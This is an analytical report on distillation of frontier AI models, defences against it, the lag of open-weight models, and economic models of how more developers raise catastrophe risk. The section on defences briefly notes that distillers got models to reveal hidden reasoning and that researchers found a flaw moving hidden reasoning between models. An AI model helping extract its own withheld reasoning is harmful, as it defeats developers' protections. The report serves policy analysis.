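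Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies allege that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train its models, but Lambert thinks the timing was too tight for Fable 5 to have affected K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected Fable 5's outputs but they arrived too late to matter much or were a tiny part of its data. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers saw no evidence for the claims and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

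People also disagree about whether a student can match its teacher. In April a White House memorandum stated that distilled models only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. A student can therefore overtake a particular teacher, but it probably needs good training of its own, and by then the leader may have a new model.

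Training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data, could largely settle how much distillation helped it. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing benchmark scores can't replace this experiment, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding, which may be easy to distil but are also the skills that a company with few chips would choose to work on first.

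The Institute for Progress probably credits distillation with too much when it attributes to it all the months by which Chinese models beat its compute-based forecast. Good researchers, published methods and any chips that analysts missed also contributed. Epoch AI's estimate of a severalfold saving is better supported, though it comes mostly from small models and open teacher models. It suggests that China would have strong models without distillation, but that distillation makes them better and gets them built sooner.

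### Defences and where they leak

Developers' first defence is to control who gets an account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so distillers buy access from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. CNAS found a relay service that lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses.

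Usage limits on each account don't help much. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, or roughly 26 a day over its 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic has responded with stricter checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes distillers had exploited most. Honest applicants in these groups now have to prove more about themselves, which some will find difficult.

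Individual accounts look normal, so developers search for patterns across many of them, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one skill. To do this, they must analyse what their customers ask. The method works badly when customers reach a model through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises not to share users' inputs or the model's answers with the model's developer, and business customers value that promise. A developer may therefore see little of a campaign that runs through Amazon.

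A developer can ban an account it suspects of distillation, but the ban alerts the distiller, who can open another. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers the account receives instead, without telling the suspect. The Next Web objected that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. That customer might be relying on the answers for medical or engineering work.

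Many developers also hide their models' reasoning and show only the final answer or a summary. This removes the most useful training material, but it also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers lose access to the reasoning too. Lambert notes that some prominent early work on reasoning relied on Gemini's visible reasoning before Google hid it. Distillers have still repeatedly got models to reveal or reconstruct their reasoning. Townsend (2026) reported in October, in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, that security researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move hidden reasoning from one model to another.

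Sharing data between labs would also help them detect distillers who spread their requests over several companies so that each sees only a fragment. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and authorities, but CNAS found that legal uncertainty slows this down. Competition law makes rivals wary of exchanging information, and the American Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS proposes that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious requests rather than their text. This would protect privacy fairly well, but a customer flagged by mistake at one company could then have trouble with all of them. Participation is also incomplete. In June, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that CNAS would build on.

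The most reliable defence is to restrict access to the model. A developer could offer its best model only inside its own apps and close the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. This would hurt the many businesses that build products on the API, and Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to risk it soon. A developer could also keep its strongest model for selected customers or for itself, so nobody else could distil it.

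Even then, distillers can still use conversations that have already taken place. Customers have copies of a model's responses, and a distiller can buy these from third parties without contacting the developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct campaigns. Chinese labs can also distil from one another. Once one of them has trained on an American model and published the result, the others can use its model as the teacher. Lambert suspects that open models may also be easier to learn from.

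## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

A rival that cannot steal or distil a model can wait for another developer to publish weights of similar quality. If that happens a few months later, the rival can download them and get most of what a theft would have given it. The length of that wait limits what securing the weights can achieve.

### How to measure the lag

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The open-weight lag on such an index is how much earlier a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model.

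*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka on 3 December 2026, measures the lag with an index that the evaluator Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag drops whenever someone publishes a strong open-weight model and then grows by a day each day until the next one, so release-day figures understate the average lag.

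Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It calculated the lag for each day using its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors open models, and the average rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

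The average gap in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, which also suggests that four months is a somewhat low estimate of the lag.

### Three months, four months or ten

Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is small, and other measurements differ on whether the lag is growing.

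The lag seems to have shrunk in cybersecurity, at least until the summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI warned that its result does not cover abilities other than hacking, and that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April.

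In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and restricted access to it. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) rated GLM-5.3 lower, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

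80,000 Hours puts Chinese models, most of which are open, six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. For December, Raschka puts the lag at three months for the best Chinese open-weight model and almost six for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. By his count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, a shorter lag than those of earlier open models, which ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 days for DeepSeek's R1.

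Extrapolating these trends is risky. In June, Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that open models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *Prediction*). He doubted this himself, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding. On 3 December, open models were still three months behind on Raschka's index.

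### Whether benchmarks flatter the followers

Scores on public benchmarks can overstate what a model can do, because developers can train on material that resembles the questions, deliberately or not. This is harder when the questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compares the two kinds of benchmark. For each of 17 benchmarks, it records when a closed model and an open model first passed each score threshold, usually set every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

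Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag on both was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models. The team also relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, for many judgements about which results to include, though the team checked some of these and overruled a few.

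Still, the difference between public and private tests is large, and there are other reasons to think it is partly real. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag is even larger on real work, since the big closed labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though the measured lag was close to its minimum at the time. But it thinks GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for, so open models may have become more useful while falling further behind on some tests.

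Artificial Analysis (2026) has added more private test sets to its main index to prevent gaming, and since October most of the index has been based on private data. In late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka's three-month estimate therefore probably understates K3.1 Pro's lag in overall ability.

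A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved a lot. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the index used for that comparison.

| Measured by | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
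|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| WeirdML team | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
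| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6.5 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

About six months seems a better central estimate of the lag in general ability than Epoch AI's headline figure of four. Epoch AI's stricter rule gives six months, which also lies between the public and private results.

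### The most that perfect security can add

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at month 0. A thief would copy its weights after *T* months, and an open-weight model of equal ability will appear after *L* months. Without security, the rival behind the theft gets this level of ability at month *T*. With perfect security, it gets it at month *L* at the latest, by downloading the open model. So security delays the rival by at most

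*L* − *T* months,

and by nothing if the open model would have come out before the theft.

If a closed model would be stolen after one month and a comparable open model arrives after four, perfect security adds at most three months to the developer's lead. If the open model arrives after twelve months, security can add up to eleven.

| Open model arrives after | Most that security adds if the theft would come after 1 month | After 3 months |
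|---|---|---|
| 2 months (K3.1 Pro at release) | 1 month | 0 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 3 months | 1 month |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter rule) | 5 months | 3 months |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 8 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |

This gain doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. A rival that steals every new model stays one month behind the leader, while a rival that downloads every new open model stays perhaps four to six months behind. Perfect security therefore increases the rival's lag by perhaps three to five months in total.

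The gain may be smaller than *L* − *T*, because a rival with chips and good researchers may build an equally capable model before anyone publishes one.

The formula covers only weights. Algorithmic secrets can help a rival build models that nobody has published, so they can still be useful after an open model is released. Protecting these secrets could therefore delay a rival for longer than *L* − *T* months.

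### What would make the limit higher

Published lags count from the day a closed model was released or announced, but the formula counts from the end of training. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the lag from the end of training is seven months. A theft one month after training would then give the rival a head start of six months, not the three months calculated from the published lag.

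Developers hold back some of their best models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Epoch AI acknowledges that its average probably understates the lag, partly because of this practice, since its index includes only models with enough public test results. Security therefore matters most for models that developers haven't released.

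The measured lag is also backward-looking. Each figure gives either the time open models took to match an earlier closed model or the age of the closed-model score they match today. The formula requires the time open models will take to match the newest closed model, which nobody can measure yet. If closed models have just pulled ahead, as the autumn scores suggest, open models may take longer to catch up than they did before.

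The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That estimate is probably too high. But if it were right and American companies stopped distillation completely, *L* would roughly double to about 13 months, and security that prevented a theft after one month could then add up to 12 months to the lag.

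The lag of Chinese models may have started to grow. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the US had tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, that Z.ai had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that stronger defences against distillation were a problem for DeepSeek. It expected the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months. That forecast is based on a few weeks of news, and K3.1 Pro lagged by only 64 days at release, which is evidence against it.

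Open developers could also stop publishing their best weights, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report, says that the industry analysis firm RedMonk found developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons instead of safety reviews. Moonshot and Alibaba have both put tighter licences on their largest models. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

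Safety may also become a reason to withhold weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety, and that a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese lab had publicly done so before. Other companies still publish weights for now. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's in November, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December.

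If they all stopped releasing weights, the effect would depend on the thief. A criminal group that can't train its own frontier model would have nothing to download, so good security could keep it from getting a model of a given ability for years. Alibaba or Moonshot would use their own models, so the relevant *L* for them would be their own lag of several months.

A few months could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. If research went three times as fast, a three-month delay would cover nine months of progress at today's rate. The follower would probably speed up less because its models are weaker, so the gap in ability would widen. Models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and these skills are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR,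 a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Whether the extra months would make anyone safer depends on what the leader does with them.

### How many developers are close to the frontier

One can count frontier developers with the same method, by measuring how long ago another developer's model first beat each developer's best score. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index on 28 May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 points. Google's best model scored 156.6, a level OpenAI had passed on 5 March, so Google was just under three months behind. Anthropic was a little over three months behind and Meta almost four. Moonshot and Alibaba followed at just over six months, then Z.ai and xAI at almost ten.

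These figures look more exact than they are. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for individual models are roughly ten points wide, and Google, Anthropic and Meta were within two points of one another. Anthropic would probably have ranked higher if it had not restricted Mythos Preview.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead on Artificial Analysis's main index, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. In early December, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were all ahead of every Chinese model on that index. Raschka put the lag of K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 93 days, so those four American companies were probably all within about three months of the best model. Moonshot was slightly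 more than three months behind, and Amazon was a few days less than six months behind.

| Distance from the best model | Late May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months | 2: OpenAI, Google | 4: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta |
| Within 6 months | 4: also Anthropic, Meta | 6: also Moonshot, Amazon |
| Within 12 months | At least 8: also Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, xAI | Probably at least 9: also Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI |

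The two columns use different indexes, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. The increase from two to four in the first row is the least convincing, since Anthropic missed the limit in May by only about a week. Amazon's arrival is more convincing. It is a rich American company with its own chips, so weight security at other companies was never likely to keep it out.

The number of frontier developers has probably grown over a longer period. In December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, all of the world's most advanced AI companies were American, and by the end of 2026 several Chinese companies were within a year of the best model. But the most advanced Chinese developers have not obviously gained on the leaders. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's updated R1 was a little over five months behind on 28 May 2025, and a year later Moonshot and Alibaba were a little over six months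 behind.

If "a few months" means three to six, there are now four to six frontier developers. That number is likely to change with the next few releases, and Moonshot may no longer be one of them if the limits on Chinese companies' chips and distillation are effective.

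## How the number of developers changes the risk

An additional frontier developer can raise the risk because it is one more organisation that could cause a disaster, and because its presence may push the others to move faster or take less care. The first effect is mostly arithmetic, but the second depends on how developers respond to one another. The economists who have modelled these responses disagree about whether more rivals always increase the risk.

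### One failure is enough

Suppose each of *n* developers causes a disaster with probability *p*, independently of the others. The world escapes only if all of them avoid it, so the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but if it were 5%, three developers would together carry a risk of 14% and ten would carry a risk of 40%. The four to six frontier developers of late 2026 would carry 19% to 26%.

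Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and may all trust the same faulty safety test. If half of each developer's 5% comes from a flaw that is present either in every lab's model or in none, the total risk grows more slowly as developers are added. If the whole 5% comes from such a flaw, the total stays at 5% however many developers there are.

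| Developers | All risk separate | Half of it shared | All of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If three careful developers each pose a 1% risk and a careless one poses a 20% risk, the combined risk is 22%. It would hardly change if one of the careful developers left, but would fall to 3% if the careless one did. Keeping the number of developers small therefore does little unless it keeps out the careless ones, so Ladish's claim that thieves are likely to be worse than average matters for the security argument.

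A careful developer might even lower the total risk, by finding and sharing a reliable way to make advanced AI safe or by showing convincingly that a common training method is dangerous. With fewer developers, fewer would be looking for such results. But companies have commercial reasons to keep these findings to themselves, and one lab's safe model does not stop another lab from releasing a dangerous one soon afterwards.

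### Cutting safety to stay ahead

The arithmetic treats *p* as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition changes *p*. Most later models of the AI race cite the paper.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

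A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ in capability and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gives up the race if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

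*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and causes a disaster 40% of the time. With an enmity of 1, it causes one 70% of the time.

Extra teams raise the danger because they tend to shrink the lead. If capabilities are random, the average gap between the best two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives these disaster probabilities when *μ* is 2:

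| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 65% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two with an enmity of 1, so a few bitter rivals aren't necessarily safer than a slightly larger number of friendlier ones. The researchers suggested encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain.

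If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. This happens only when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. With *μ* at 2, the same change raises it from 19% to 44%. So extra teams reduce the risk mainly where it is already small.

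Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI companies. It has only one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a company that comes second usually keeps developing its own AI. Including the risk from the losers would make extra teams more dangerous than they appear in the table. The model also draws every team's capability from the same range, so an extra team is on average as good as the others.

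### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom, but it slows the firm down and makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

The main comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, so the more firms there are, the less each one has. Each firm then spends a larger share of its resources on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

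They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from reaching AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

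A hypothetical example shows why staying in the race can be rational. Suppose each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 40 by winning, and that four racing firms carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. Each firm has a 17.5% chance (70% × ¼) of winning without a catastrophe, which is worth 7, and an expected loss of 30 from catastrophe, for an expected net loss of 23. If one firm dropped out, the risk might fall only to 28%, and that firm would expect to lose 28. It therefore stays in the race, although all four would prefer that nobody raced.

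*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when rivals choose to deploy a risky technology. Under some conditions they deploy it early even though the expected value is negative, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of those conditions. This happens only when most of the prize goes to one player and a failure harms everyone. Competing firms therefore cannot be relied on to correct the danger once they recognise it.

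Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. With so few firms, restricting chips, a common proposal for slowing AI down, could make the remaining firms less safe. The model does not show whether four to six frontier developers is above or below the critical number, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

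### Why two rivals can be worse than five

One of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who each decide how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning. But if any player loosens them past a limit that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

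Polborn gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it could, any sufficiently powerful bomb would do it, whether American or German. In this extreme case, where all developers share the same cause of risk, a second or tenth developer adds no risk of its own unless it builds something more powerful than the others do.

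Only the least restrained player determines the risk, so any player who is more careful loses power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, even those who would prefer to be more cautious. Polborn shows that this level depends only on the most reckless player, the one who values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe.

Adding more players weakens the temptation to loosen restrictions, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins. In Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, the temptation is proportional to

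*v*(*N* − 1) / [*N*(*N* + *v*)],

where *N* is the number of players and *v* is the value the most reckless player puts on winning, as a multiple of its loss from a catastrophe. If *v* is 0.5, this equals 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. The worst number is two whenever *v* is below 1, that is, whenever even the most reckless player would rather lose the race than risk an even chance of victory or catastrophe. Above 1, three players can be worse than two.

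The formula holds *v* constant. If a third player joins who values winning twice as much as the other two, the temptation rises from 0.100 to 0.167. A larger group is also more likely to include someone very reckless. In practice, this could cancel the benefit of having more competitors.

The 2025 and 2026 models make different assumptions about what an extra developer brings. In Polborn's 2025 model, each player has the whole technology, and the only drawback of tighter restrictions is less power. In the 2026 model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, so whatever they use for speed is unavailable for safety. A fixed pool describes a single year fairly well, because the supply of advanced chips is limited. It fits a longer period less well, because entrants such as Amazon bring their own money and chipmakers expand production. At AI companies, work on speed and safety competes for the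 same chips and researchers, so the 2026 model is the better guide to how they behave, though not necessarily to how much another competitor matters.

### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the number of developers affects their speed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

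A lab's payoff is the product of three factors:

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

- The first is the probability that no catastrophe happens. *H* is the danger that all labs together accumulate during the period, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the payoff of every lab.
- The second reduces the payoff for each month the lab has to wait. *T* is the number of months until it finishes, and *r* is the monthly discount rate.
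- The third is what the lab receives if everyone survives. It keeps its business, worth *B*, and wins a prize *Π* for commercial leadership with probability *p*, which is higher for labs that finish earlier.

Working more slowly reduces the danger because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before the models become very capable. Gan calls the danger avoided by one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. When all labs use 50% of their computing power for research, *V* is 8.3% a month, so a month's delay by all of them would lower *H* by 0.083.

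A lab that delays on its own avoids only its share of that, *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labs. The delay costs it *r* in waiting and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* in lost chances of the prize. It accepts the delay only if the danger avoided is worth at least as much as both costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that *V* has to reach:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

- *r* is 0.25% a month. If one decision-maker set the pace for every lab, it would be the whole hurdle.
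- *N* multiplies *r* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the danger that its own speed creates. With three labs, *Nr* is 0.75%.
- *κ* measures how much an early finish helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of one month raises a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8%, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.
- *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from whom the lab can take the prize.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). Gan sets the prize at three times the value of one lab's business, so *π* is one half with three labs.

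With three labs, competition for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, to the hurdle, bringing it to about 8.3%. Each lab speeds up until the value of a month reaches its hurdle.

| Labs | A lab's gain from each month saved | Hurdle | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
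| 4 | 2.66% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's probabilities are not forecasts. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that three competing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, and chose *κ* so that the model produced that share. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and the model determines only how the other rows differ from it. The 95% for four labs is the maximum, since the other 5% goes to safety.

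The model also works only for some inputs. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes three labs settle at 50%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% therefore cannot use this version of the model to estimate how much a fourth lab would matter.

### Does each lab really speed up?

A lab's gain from each month saved barely changes from row to row and is slightly lower with four labs than with three. The hurdle still rises because Gan's main version holds the total danger from the industry constant at any given speed. Each lab's model accounts for a third of that danger with three labs but only a quarter with four, so each lab has less reason to slow down. The extra speed therefore comes mostly from each lab being responsible for less of the danger, and hardly at all from fiercer competition for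 the prize.

There is no obvious reason why one company's model would become less dangerous when another company enters the market, so Gan also tried a version in which each lab's danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. The hurdle, which is then three times the lab's gain from each month saved, is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab can be slower with four or five labs than with three because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain.

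In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five. If the labs' speed didn't change, a fourth lab would raise the risk from 75% to 84%, and the others' small slowdown offsets only part of that increase. Each additional lab is another chance for disaster, and here that matters more than the change in racing. This version seems closer to reality. It gives a weaker reason than Gan's main result to believe that fewer developers means less racing, but still a good reason to believe that fewer developers means less risk.

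### Falling behind in a laboratory race

In the models, developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed 338 online participants who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also earned them more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of a setback that would make them lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

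The researchers' two preregistered predictions both failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who disliked risk in a separate test did not play more safely. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In a level race, participants who had just played safe had almost twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it.

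The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a slightly different analysis. When only the participant had just chosen unsafe development, a larger lead was weakly associated with higher odds of an unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone relied on them.

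The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because it always had two players. Its risk fell only on the player who took it, while the models are about disasters that harm everyone. It does support the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors who can see each other's choices, and one careless newcomer could start that spread.

### When the extra developer is a thief

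In most of these models, the extra developer resembles the others. An organisation that reached the frontier by stealing a model would probably have fewer chips, and perhaps less concern for safety. These differences change some of the results a great deal.

The weakest-link arithmetic still applies when a model is stolen, but the risks from the two copies are not independent, because the stolen copy has the same flaws as the original. If the victim's risk is 5% and half of it comes from flaws in the model itself, a thief as careful as the victim would raise the total to about 7%. A second developer with an unrelated model and the same 5% risk would raise it to almost 10%. If a careless thief's handling of the model, such as removing safeguards, added a separate risk of 10%, the total would be 14.5%.

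In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams affects the winner's safety, so a thief that ends up third or lower has no effect on it. A thief with few chips would often rank that low, unless computing power matters less than the quality of the stolen model.

The main result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also applies poorly to theft, which does not divide a fixed pool of chips, since the victim keeps all its chips and the thief uses its own. The paper's explanation of why firms race at an expected loss still applies, because the thief would suffer from anyone else's catastrophe whether or not it joined the race.

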